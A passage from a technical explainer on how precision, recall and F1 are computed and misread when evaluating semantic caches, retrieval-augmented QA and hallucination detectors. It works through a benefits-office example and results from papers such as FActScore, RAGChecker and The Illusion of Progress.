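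Their limit is a share of all questions, including those the cache does not answer. At a threshold of 0.80, the benefits office gives wrong answers to 7% of all claimants but to 13% of those who get an answer. Only the 13% corresponds to precision, and a buyer who reads "7% errors" could easily confuse the two.

### Errors that remain when no text is invented

The most obvious error is returning the wrong entry. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) tested 20 deliberately difficult pairs of questions, such as one pair about the prices of an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 16 Pro. Cosine similarity alone, with a threshold of only 0.40, would have accepted all 20 as matches. A further check, which rejects a match if either question names something the other does not, blocked 15 of them. A higher similarity threshold might also have blocked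 some of the pairs, but possibly many good matches too.

*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a more extreme result. On 10,000 synthetic prompts, every answer that the similarity-based cache GPTCache reused was wrong. The prompts had similar structures but different details, and a cache that required exact matches found no answers to reuse. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often GPTCache fails on ordinary questions, but it shows how badly similarity works when the answer depends on a single name or number. Benefits questions are often like this, since a claimant aged 17 and one aged 18 may word their questions almost identically.

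Matching errors can also cause a system to skip other safeguards. In KumbhDoot's published procedure, the system looks for a stored answer before checking the message for emergency phrases. A pilgrim's report of a lost child could therefore get a stored answer about something else if the two were similar enough. Sakalkar and colleagues call the emergency path the most serious limitation of their design, but their concern is that its keywords can miss indirect wording.

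An entry can also fit only part of the question. The handbook's 30-day rule answers "How long do I have to appeal?" but may not be enough for a claimant who adds that she was in hospital when the decision arrived. Adding a condition can change the answer while barely changing the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Validity* counts a match as valid only if the stored answer satisfies the whole question, including its conditions. Chinchor's rules would give a partial match half credit. Suppose 450 answers are counted as valid at a threshold of 0.80, but 60 of them fit only part of the question. Precision is then 0.75 under the strict rule, 0.81 with half credit and 0.87 if the grader overlooks the problem.

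Outdated entries are harder to catch, because the test itself may be out of date. If graders approved the savings limit of 6,000 before the legislature raised it, the test will keep counting that entry as valid, and precision will stay the same while the advice gets worse. KumbhDoot's records carry a validity period and a revocation status for this reason. But the copy on pilgrims' phones changes only with a new app release, so Sakalkar and colleagues warn against relying on it for advice that changes quickly. An office that updates its entries has to update its test labels too.

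### Gaps in the collection

Recall counts only items in the collection, so an answer that nobody stored can't count as missed. In the benefits office's test, 200 questions have an answer in the handbook but no entry, and none of them affects recall.

The office could even raise its recall by deleting entries. Suppose the 150 covered questions for which the system fails to return a valid answer at a threshold of 0.80 all depend on 40 entries that it never returns. If the office deletes those entries, every claimant gets the same response as before, but the number of covered questions falls from 600 to 450, so recall rises from 0.75 to 1 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.93.

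The missing figure is coverage, the share of questions that have a valid entry in the collection. The 300 entries cover 600 of the 800 questions that the handbook can answer, so coverage is 0.75. Multiplying coverage by the original recall, also 0.75, gives 0.56, the share of those 800 questions that get a valid answer. To measure coverage, the office must collect questions from claimants. If it rewords its own entries to make test questions, every question will have an entry and coverage will be 1.

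Collections of stored answers can be very small. *Triggered urn models for frequently asked questions (FAQ)* (2026) cites a US State Department website with 37 questions and answers for prospective students. It also describes collections that grow when someone asks a question not yet in them. These collections fill a gap only after someone has gone without an answer.

Stanley and Lettie say the main drawback of stored answers is having to write them all in advance, and add that an organisation may struggle to identify every high-stakes question. A language model can save writing time by drafting the entries for people to approve before the system opens to the public, but the office still has to guess what claimants will ask.

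Gaps in the stored answers cause different errors when a language model writes the response. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* compared ChatGPT with and without a document of frequently asked questions, using questions from patients deciding whether to consent to treatment. The version with the document scored higher for relevance, accuracy and completeness. It still hallucinated in five cases, and in four of them the document lacked the information. A stored-answer system would have declined those four questions or returned the nearest entry, depending on its threshold.

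### Stored answers compared with generated ones

*HybridRAG* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct comparison. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote about 130,000 questions and answers from 1,261 documents in seven fields, including law and public administration. The system returns a stored answer when a new question is close enough to a stored one. Otherwise, a much smaller model writes an answer using the passages that the three closest stored questions came from. In the baseline, the smaller model writes every answer. One version of the system uses the same extracted text as the baseline, while the full version also uses tables and figures.

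They tested all three on 8,498 questions. The scores are word-overlap F1, in per cent, which compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. This is calculated differently from F1 over whole answers.

| Field and small model | Always generated | Stored answers, same text | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Llama 3.2 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 31.1 |
| Law, Qwen 2.5 | 19.4 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
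| Administration, Llama 3.2 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Administration, Qwen 2.5 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| All seven fields, Llama 3.2 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 24.4 |
| All seven fields, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

With the same text, stored answers barely changed Llama's scores but clearly improved Qwen's. Kim and colleagues credit the stored answers with the improvement, but much of it may have had other causes. At a threshold of 0.9, their example setting, stored answers were used for only 13% of the questions. The small model wrote the rest, using passages chosen differently from the baseline's. The stored answers also came from a stronger model than the generated ones.

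Their threshold test is more informative. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised the share of responses that came from stored answers to 80%, and the quality of the responses fell. The stored answers had not changed, so quality probably fell because more of them were given to questions they did not fit. With Llama, the full version of the system did cut the average response time from 1.7 to 0.9 seconds. These results don't show how answers written or approved by people would compare.

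Whether stored answers are the better choice also depends on which model would otherwise write the answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) measures hallucination rates in systems that write answers from retrieved legal text. A system using Llama3-8B hallucinated in 46.6% of its answers to one category of questions about European data protection law, while GPT-5 had a rate of 0% in several settings. A stored-answer system has a hallucination rate of 0% by design, but at a threshold of 0.80, 13% of the answers the benefits office's system gives are still wrong, and comparing hallucination rates alone would leave out those errors.

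### Retriever scores mistaken for answer scores

When a language model writes or extracts an answer from retrieved passages, an evaluator can score the retriever (the search program) or the final answer. Astrino rightly reports the two scores separately, because they can be far apart. On MS MARCO, Astrino's retriever found a relevant passage for only 62% of the queries, yet a second language model judged just 6.2% of 500 answers to be hallucinated. The judge checked whether the retrieved passages supported the answer, so an answer that faithfully repeated an irrelevant passage would pass.

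In *Assisting Patients with Reliable Information Gathering*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system from posts on a forum for people with schizophrenia. A retriever selects passages, and a second model, the reader, copies out the words that answer the question. Yin and colleagues define precision as the share of the reader's answers that are correct, and recall as the share of relevant documents that the retriever finds. Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

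That precision counts correct answers as true positives, while the recall counts relevant documents, so the resulting F1 does not describe the performance of either the retriever or the reader. Suppose 100 patients each ask a question, and the retriever finds every relevant document, but the reader answers only one question and gets it right. Precision, recall and F1 are all 1 by these definitions, even though 99 patients got no answer.

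The published scores don't fit the definitions either. On the schizophrenia questions, recall rises from 71.3% to 88.0% when BioBERT replaces DistilBERT as the reader, although recall as defined doesn't depend on the reader. The best system has a precision of 90.3%, a recall of 91.6% and an F1 of 88.5%. The harmonic mean of two numbers always lies between them, and here it would be 90.9%. F1 is below both precision and recall in all 18 rows of the results. Averaging a separate F1 for each question could cause this, but Yin and colleagues don't describe doing so.

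They also report exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. The best system in their results table scores 57.7% there and 61.7% in their text. Averaging or multiplying exact match with the retriever's recall would be another mistake, because it would count most of the retriever's failures twice. If the retriever misses the passage, the reader will usually fail to produce the right words, which already lowers exact match. Some correct answers also fail exact match. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the reference answer is "He is afraid to leave the house", and a system that answers "He is afraid of leaving the house" gets no credit.

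## Word-overlap F1 between a generated answer and a reference answer

The answer "He is afraid of leaving the house" scored 0 on exact match because the reference answer was "He is afraid to leave the house", but its word-overlap F1 was 0.67. Evaluators often report both scores, a practice that spread with SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016. Each SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and a program answers by copying a few words from it.

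SQuAD's scoring program first normalises both texts. It puts them in lower case, deletes punctuation, deletes "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. Exact match is 1 if the normalised texts are identical and 0 if they are not. For F1, the program counts the words that the two texts share, and a word that appears twice in both counts twice. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the system's answer. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. Then:

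F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The two sentences about leaving the house have six words each after normalisation and share four, so F1 is 8/12, or 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score. It then averages the scores over all questions.

Word-overlap F1 counts matching words as true positives, not grounded answers. Unlike System A's 0.82, a word-overlap F1 of 0.82 therefore means only that a system's answers share most of their wording with the references.

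Normalisation can also cause errors. Deleting punctuation correctly makes "6,000" match "6000", but it also turns both "$12.50" and "$1,250" into "1250", so an answer that gave a $12.50 payment as $1,250, a hundred times too much, would count as an exact match.

### The 30-day deadline

Suppose a claimant asks the benefits office's assistant how long she has to appeal, and the reference answer is "30 days".

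| Response | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "You must file the appeal within 30 days of the decision letter" | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Thirty days" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "60 days" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "I can't find that in the handbook" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full sentence is grounded, correct and more useful than the bare number, but it scores only 0.33 because eight of its ten normalised words are not in the reference, "30 days". The false deadline, "60 days", scores 0.50 because it shares the word "days" with the reference. "Thirty days" is correct but also scores 0.50, because "thirty" does not match "30".

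The refusal scores 0, although it would do the claimant less harm than a false deadline. Its score also depends on its wording. "The handbook does not say how many days you have" would score 0.18, again because of "days". (SQuAD 2.0, a later version with unanswerable questions, scores an empty answer by a separate rule.)

A longer reference would not solve the problem. If the office used the full sentence as the reference, the same sentence with "60" in place of "30" would score 0.90, while the correct answer "30 days" would score 0.33. F1 weights every word equally, but in this answer the number matters far more than the other words.

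### How the scores compare with human judgements

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) measured how well such scores agree with human judgments. Four language models, GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Flan-T5 and Alpaca, produced 1,200 answers to questions from three datasets. With each question, the models received retrieved passages, including one that contained the answer. Graduate students judged 961 of the answers correct and 239 incorrect. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so the results describe how the metrics scored answers from earlier models.

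Exact match accepted only 22% of the correct answers. The correct answers had a median F1 of 0.33, the same as the full sentence about the appeal, and only 39% reached 0.50. (Adlakha and colleagues also give 39% as the share that F1 wrongly rejected, but that can't be right, because a median of 0.33 means at least half scored below 0.50.) Adlakha and colleagues then examined 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less. In 61% of these, the answer was more elaborate than the reference.

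High scores were much more reliable. Only one of the 239 incorrect answers was an exact match, and just 3.8% had an F1 of at least 0.50. Incorrect answers with high overlap, like "60 days", were therefore rare in this sample, but they would probably be more common in a test made up mostly of dates and amounts.

Word-overlap recall agreed with human judgments better than F1 did, because recall does not penalise extra words. The choice of metric also changed which model scored higher. On a set of real Google queries, a small model trained on the dataset's own short answers had an F1 of 54% and a recall of 54%, while Llama-2 had an F1 of 10% and a recall of 59%. Part of the 44-point gap in F1 therefore arose because Llama-2 tended to answer in full sentences.

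Recall is easy to inflate, however. An assistant that listed every deadline in the handbook would score 1 on the appeal question. Invented additions don't lower recall either. In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, a user asks where the band One Direction is from. GPT-3.5 correctly answers London, England, but adds that the band is from Mullingar, which the passage it received does not mention. The answer's recall is 1 because it contains the whole reference, even though the answer is hallucinated.

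### Overlap with the passage

Adlakha and colleagues measured grounding, which they call faithfulness, by comparing each answer with the passage the model had received. They proposed knowledge precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the passage. Earlier researchers had used knowledge F1, which also takes account of how much of the passage appears in the answer. This lowers the score of every short answer, even though an answer doesn't need to repeat the whole passage.

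Suppose the handbook passage reads "A claimant must file an appeal within 30 days of the decision letter. The office will reply within 60 days." After normalisation, the passage has 16 words. It contains every word of the ten-word full-sentence answer except "you", so that answer's knowledge precision is 0.90. The answer "30 days" has a knowledge precision of 1 but a knowledge F1 of only 0.22, because it covers just two of the passage's 16 words.

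"60 days" also has a knowledge precision of 1, because both words are in the passage. But there they describe the office's deadline for replying, not the claimant's deadline for appealing. Knowledge precision can detect words that aren't in the passage, but not a false statement made from the passage's own words.

In this part of the study, the students judged whether a passage known to be relevant supported each of 544 answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and their judgements. A correlation of 1 means the metric ranked the answers exactly as the students did, and 0 means no relationship.

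| Human judgement | Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Exact match | 0.27 |
| Correctness | Word-overlap F1 | 0.47 |
| Correctness | Word-overlap recall | 0.60 |
| Correctness | GPT-4 as grader | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | Knowledge F1 | −0.10 |
| Faithfulness | Knowledge precision | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness | GPT-4 as grader | 0.55 |

As a grader, knowledge precision came close to GPT-4 at almost no cost and did far better than GPT-3.5, which had a correlation of 0.24. But people judged about 85% of the answers fully supported, so the faithfulness results depend on fewer than 90 answers that were not fully supported. A correlation of 0.50 is also too weak to determine whether a particular answer is safe to show a claimant.

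### Overlap scores as labels for testing detectors

Researchers need answers labeled as hallucinated or not to test a hallucination detector. Many derive these labels from ROUGE, a family of overlap scores designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the generated and reference answers, even with other words in between, and computes F1 from its length. Researchers label an answer hallucinated if its score is below a threshold, often 0.3.

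ROUGE programs normally keep articles, so the full sentence about the appeal has twelve words and scores 4/14, or 0.29. It would get the label "hallucinated", while "60 days", at 0.50, would pass. With a two-word reference, every answer of twelve or more words scores below 0.3, even if it contains the exact reference.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how such labels affect detectors' measured performance. They had small Llama and Mistral models answer questions from three datasets without documents, so "hallucinated" here means false. They labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as grader, and counted refusals as hallucinations. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one (0.5 for guessing).

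The table shows some of their results for Mistral on real Google queries.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank (how varied the model's internal representations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

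Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Semantic entropy moved from last to first among the four detectors in the table. The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes effective rank, an indicator that Janiak and colleagues had adapted themselves, as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

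Answer length predicted ROUGE labels so well because ROUGE gives long answers low scores. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information, and after four repetitions AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The link between length and errors is not entirely an artefact of ROUGE, though, because a model's accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when they asked it for verbose answers instead of concise ones.

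The size of the distortion depended heavily on the model. With Llama, perplexity's score barely changed on the same queries, from 0.709 to 0.700, and rose from 0.733 to 0.789 on trivia questions. Llama's answers fit the references better, so fewer labels needed correcting.

GPT-4o-mini's labels also contain errors. Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE's and GPT-4o-mini's labels with human judgements on 200 of Mistral's answers. Each method caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. People agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures are not general error rates. The comparison still supports preferring GPT-4o-mini's labels to ROUGE's.

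### Additions that the reference can't reveal

Some developers also train systems with word-overlap F1, rewarding answers that score higher. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, warn that a system trained this way gets most of its reward for matching the reference and loses little for unsupported additions. In their example, a system correctly answers that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, then adds how long construction took and how many rivets were used, which the supplied passage does not mention.

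These additions do not lower recall. They lower F1, but only by making the answer longer. If the reference is "1889", the first sentence of the answer scores 0.29, and adding the second lowers the score to 0.08. A second sentence of the same length taken faithfully from the passage would lower it by exactly as much. With a long reference, one invented number barely lowers F1, as in the appeal sentence that scored 0.90.

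Jia and colleagues therefore also measure the answer hallucination rate, the share of answers with at least one claim that GPT-4o-mini judges unsupported by the supplied evidence. The table shows results for the language model Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, a dataset for studying hallucination in systems that answer from retrieved text.

| System | Word-overlap F1 (%) | Answer hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
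| Answers from passages, no further training | 34.67 | 51.29 |
| The same, after training on example answers | 44.49 | 53.06 |
| MMOA-RAG, rewarded for F1 | 46.30 | 31.98 |
| Jia and colleagues' system, rewarded for F1 and a low risk of hallucination | 47.89 | 21.24 |

Training on example answers raised F1 by almost ten points, but the hallucination rate also went up slightly. Both measures also rose for the two other language models tested. For one of these, Llama2-13B, F1 rose from 32.60% to 41.87% and the hallucination rate from 44.27% to 52.37%. A developer who looked only at F1 would have seen this as clear progress. In the last two rows of the table, F1 differs by less than two points, but the hallucination rate falls by a third.

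The hallucination rates depend on GPT-4o-mini's grading. A second grader, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar rates for Jia and colleagues' own system, 21.11% with Qwen3-8B and 24.12% with Llama2-13B, where GPT-4o-mini had given 27.69%. But Jia and colleagues don't report Qwen2.5-7B's grades for the competing systems, so this doesn't confirm the gap between those systems and their own.

The new reward also has a weakness that matters for domain-restricted systems. It subtracts 0.08 times an estimated risk of hallucination from the F1 score. In one reported case, the question asked why a grand duke's wife had died, and none of the selected passages gave a cause. The system answered "not mentioned", which was accurate for those passages. But the answer earned no F1 because the reference was "stroke", and a high risk estimate reduced the reward further.

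### When word overlap is good enough

Word-overlap F1 takes very little computing, and anyone with the same answers, references and scoring program will get the same result years later. Using a language model as a grader costs money for every answer, and its scores may change when the provider updates or withdraws it. Adlakha and colleagues chose recall over GPT-4 for their large comparisons because of GPT-4's cost and the systematic biases that studies had found in such graders.

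Researchers still use the metric for these reasons, though often alongside others. *WorldMemArena* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI agents store and use memories, scores answers to more than 24,000 questions with a language-model grader, F1 and BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation. It uses all three to reduce the bias of any single metric. Comparing the grader's scores with F1 can reveal errors in either, but BLEU adds less because, like F1, it penalises correct answers that use different words.

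Overlap works best when answers are short and have only one natural form. In a preprint by Janiak and colleagues, ROUGE's labels agreed better with GPT-4o-mini's when the models were given five examples of short answers to follow. With GPT-4o-mini's labels as the standard, the F1 of ROUGE's labels rose from 0.81 to 0.88 for Llama and from 0.76 to 0.82 for Mistral. Mistral's accuracy on the Google queries was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by GPT-4o-mini without the examples, and 20.9% and 35.8% with them.

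Some of the errors come from the fixed threshold. Even without the examples, ROUGE's ranking of the answers agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels better than the rankings from the four other automatic metrics in the comparison, including two designed to check facts. A threshold chosen for the length of a particular system's answers might therefore produce fewer wrong labels than 0.3 does, though it would still pass "60 days".

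For questions about deadlines and amounts, the benefits office could ask its assistant to put just the figure in a separate field and score that field by exact match. The wrong answer "60 days" would then score 0. The office would have to keep decimal points when normalising, and list "thirty days" as a second reference answer. A grader would still need to check the explanation the claimant reads, either as a whole or claim by claim.

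## Precision and recall over the claims and citations in an answer

Suppose a claimant asks a benefits office's assistant how to appeal, and it replies: "You must appeal in writing within 30 days of the decision letter. The office will reply within 60 days. You may bring someone to the hearing, and your payments will continue in the meantime." The office's handbook supports everything except the promise about payments, which appears nowhere in it. A grader who judges answers as a whole has to label this one hallucinated, the same label an entirely invented answer would get, whereas grading each claim would distinguish the two.

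### The supported share of an answer

The grader first splits the answer into claims, each a single statement that someone can check:

1. The appeal must be in writing.
2. The deadline is 30 days from the decision letter.
3. The office will reply within 60 days.
4. The claimant may bring someone to the hearing.
5. Payments continue during the appeal.

The grader then checks each claim against the documents and reports the share that the documents support, here 4/5, or 0.80. This share is a precision. The items are the claims the assistant made, and the positive class is "supported claim", so the four supported claims are true positives and the unsupported one is a false positive.

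The measure has several names. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, call it factual precision, while developers of document-based assistants usually call it faithfulness. The difference lies mainly in what the grader checks against. Faithfulness compares an answer with the passages the assistant received, whereas Min and colleagues compared biographies with Wikipedia. They define the score of one answer as

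f(answer) = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

and a system's FActScore as the average of f over all the answers it gave. Each answer therefore counts equally, however many claims it contains.

FActScore tested three systems on biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a language model's list of the claims in each biography, and a second group looked the claims up. This cost about $4 per biography, because each one typically contained 26 to 41 claims. The share of claims that were supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The systems are old, but two patterns in the results matter for test design, and a test made of short answers to common questions would miss them. Claims near the end of a biography were supported less often than claims near the beginning, and ChatGPT's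 score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

A claim-level score is a poor guide to how many answers contain an error. Suppose every answer has five claims. If one claim in each answer is unsupported, faithfulness is 0.80 and every answer is hallucinated. If one answer in five is entirely unsupported and the rest are fully supported, faithfulness is still 0.80, but only 20% of the answers are hallucinated. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error at the same claim-level score. If 95% of claims are supported and errors occur independently, an answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance of being free of errors. Evaluations that report faithfulness should also report the share of fully supported answers.

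The score also gives every claim the same weight. In an answer with ten claims about a medicine, either a wrong dose or a wrong date for the leaflet's last revision, as the only error, would lower the score to 0.90. Min and colleagues state this as an assumption, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the method, keeps it. For the benefits office, the false promise about payments could do far more harm than a mistake about who may attend the hearing. The office could list the kinds of claim where an error could cost people money, such as deadlines, amounts and eligibility, and report their precision separately.

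### How splitting changes the score

The method depends on where one claim ends and the next begins. *OpenFActScore* defines an atomic fact as a short statement containing a single piece of information, which leaves open how small a piece should be. The same answer about appeals can get at least four scores:

| Unit | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Each sentence | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
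| The five claims above | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| The same, with the deadline split into "there is a deadline", "it is 30 days" and "it runs from the decision letter" | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |

Splitting a supported claim raises the score, while splitting an unsupported one lowers it. If the assistant had written that payments would continue "in full and without a review", a grader might count three unsupported claims instead of one, and the score would drop to 4/7, or 0.57. Faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if the same program or people split the answers by the same rules.

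The choice between scoring sentences and scoring claims matters because a sentence often contains both supported and unsupported claims. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed the two. PerplexityAI's score fell by 50% from the best-known people to the most obscure when they counted claims, and by 64% when they counted sentences.

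Graders must also decide what to do with irrelevant claims. Min and colleagues' graders had three labels: supported, not supported and irrelevant. The published scores match the published label counts only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, where they have the same effect as unsupported ones. Leaving them out gives quite different scores:

| System | Irrelevant claims, as a share of all labels (%) | Published score (%) | Score without irrelevant claims (%) |
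|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 14.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| ChatGPT | 8.3 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 14.8 | 71.5 | 85.4 |

Neither rule suits all three systems. The irrelevant claims from InstructGPT and ChatGPT mostly elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim, so it is reasonable to count them as errors. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. This makes for a poor biography but is a different fault from making things up, so an evaluator interested in hallucination would probably prefer the 85.4%.

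### What a full answer should contain

An assistant that replied only "The appeal must be in writing" would have a faithfulness of 1. To penalise it for omissions, the evaluator needs the false negatives, which are the claims that a full answer would have contained but this one left out. The grader can find the assistant's claims in its answer, but someone has to write the list of missing ones. Cleverdon's students faced the same problem, although they had a fixed collection to search.

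Min and colleagues measured precision and left recall to later researchers. As an example of what precision misses, they give a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They also excluded refusals from the average score, because a refusal makes no claims and its precision is therefore 0/0, like System C's. A system can then raise its average by declining to write about obscure people, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims alongside the score.

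If people have written a reference answer, a grader can split that into claims too. RAGChecker, an evaluation toolkit that Ru, Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, does this. Precision is the share of the system's claims that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the system's answer contains. Suppose the office's reference answer on appeals has six claims, of which the assistant got four right and left out two. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 8 / (8 + 1 + 2), or 0.73. This precision measures agreement with the reference answer, so a claim that is in the handbook but not in the reference still lowers it. RAGChecker therefore reports faithfulness to the retrieved passages separately.

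Another writer might have put ten claims in the reference, and recall would then have been 0.40. For open questions such as "Tell me about housing benefit", nobody can say where a complete list would stop. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replace the list with a number, K, the number of facts that a reader wants. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones,

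precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

and F1@K is 0 if S is 0. A refusal therefore gets 0.

The answer about appeals has S = 4 and N = 1. At K = 4, recall is 1 and F1@K is 0.89. At K = 10, recall is 0.40 and F1@K is 0.53. The same answer scores lower at K = 10 because the evaluator assumes a claimant wants to read more.

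K is the number of facts the reader wants, regardless of which facts they are. If the assistant adds five true statements from the handbook about the office's opening hours, S rises to 9, precision and recall at K = 10 both become 0.90, and F1@K rises from 0.53 to 0.90, even though the claimant has learned nothing more about appealing. To prevent this, a grader has to remove irrelevant claims before counting. Wei and colleagues' checking procedure includes such a step, so their scores depend on how strict its relevance test is.

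A large K also favours systems that write a lot. Min and colleagues estimated automatically that the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, both had a factual precision of around 40%. Vicuna made 46 claims per biography, about 18 of them supported, while Alpaca made 17, about 7 of them supported. At K = 5, the two would tie with an F1 of 0.57. At K = 20, Vicuna would lead by about 0.56 to 0.37. But Vicuna also made about 27 unsupported claims per biography, compared with Alpaca's 10. A reader who wants a detailed biography and checks it afterwards may prefer Vicuna, but a claimant who acts on what she reads would not.

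### Recall when the list already exists

Recall is easy to define when a system has to put a fixed set of data into words. Suppose a benefits office generates decision letters from claimants' records, and every field in a record belongs in the letter. Recall is then the share of the record's fields that the letter includes.

*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) evaluates texts of this kind against data made up of triples, such as (Marie Curie, birth year, 1867). A model labels each triple as correct, incorrect or omitted in the text, and lists anything the text adds as "extra". The counts go into the formulas Chinchor used for her form-filling competition, so an incorrect triple lowers both precision and recall, an omitted one lowers only recall, and an extra one lowers only precision.

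In one example, the data contain five triples about Curie. The text gets three right, gives Krakow instead of Warsaw as her birthplace, omits the year of her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and had a husband called Pierre. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.55. The two additions are true, but they count as errors because they are not in the data.

Once the list is supplied, recall becomes easier to grade than precision. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues planted errors in matched pairs of data and text and asked models to find them. GPT-5.1, working from a prompt alone, had an F1 of 81.7% for finding omitted triples but only 18.0% for finding extra ones. A model can find omissions by looking for each triple in the text, but to find additions it has to split the text into claims and notice which ones have no counterpart in the data.

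The 18.0% score probably makes the task look harder than it is. The test scored whole triples, so a model that noticed the move to Paris but worded the relation differently from the answer key may have lost credit. A much smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 82.2% on extra triples after training on examples built the same way as the test, and some of its advantage may have come from learning the expected wording. Even so, an office that uses a prompted model to check its letters can expect it to miss additions, which are the hallucinations, more often than omissions.

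### Claims that the documents can't supply

Recall against a reference answer can also penalize a domain-restricted system for following its instructions. People write reference answers from whatever they know or can look up, but the assistant is allowed to use only the passages it has received. If those passages contain three of the reference's five claims, an assistant that uses only the passages can't get a recall above 0.60, while one that adds the other two claims from its training data can reach 1.

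Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, object to ordinary claim recall for this reason. They add that an average of such scores has no clear meaning, because the highest score an obedient system could get varies from question to question. Their correction drops every reference claim that the passages don't support:

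corrected recall = reference claims in both the passages and the answer / reference claims in the passages

The table applies both versions to three assistants that answer the same question. The question has five reference claims, three of which are in the passages, and the assistants make no claims outside these five.

| Claims from the passages | Claims from memory | Ordinary recall | Corrected recall | Faithfulness |
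|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The assistant that kept to its passages ranks last on ordinary recall and joint first on corrected recall. The correction removes the reward for using memory but doesn't penalize it, so the first two assistants tie and only faithfulness distinguishes them.

To apply the correction, an evaluator must determine which reference claims the passages support, and matching words is not enough. In an example from Song and colleagues, the question is how many state parks Virginia has, and the reference answer is 38. The retrieved passage contains 38, but it refers to the miles of the Appalachian Trail that run through a national park. Song and colleagues therefore use a second model to check whether the passage implies the claim.

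They combine the corrected recalls of many questions into an F1 by dividing their sum in two ways. Divided by the number of questions the system answered, the sum gives what they call a precision-oriented score. Divided by the number of answerable questions, it gives a recall-oriented one. The harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

F1 = 2 × sum of corrected recalls / (questions answered + answerable questions).

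The word "precision" is misleading here. An answer that contains every claim it should and ten invented ones besides has a corrected recall of 1, so the inventions leave both scores unchanged. The precision-oriented score falls only when the system omits claims or answers a question that it should have refused. (Song and colleagues also count a question as answerable if the passages support just one of its reference claims, which is a low bar.)

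Models sometimes give the reference answer when nothing in the passages supports it, and ordinary recall would count this as success. In ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4 scored 12.7% for matching the reference on questions where the passages didn't support it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.0%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Song and colleagues had trained to rely on its passages scored 8.7%. The same model had scored only 1.8% before the training, when it refused nearly every question, so the figures don't show that the training reduced such answers. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

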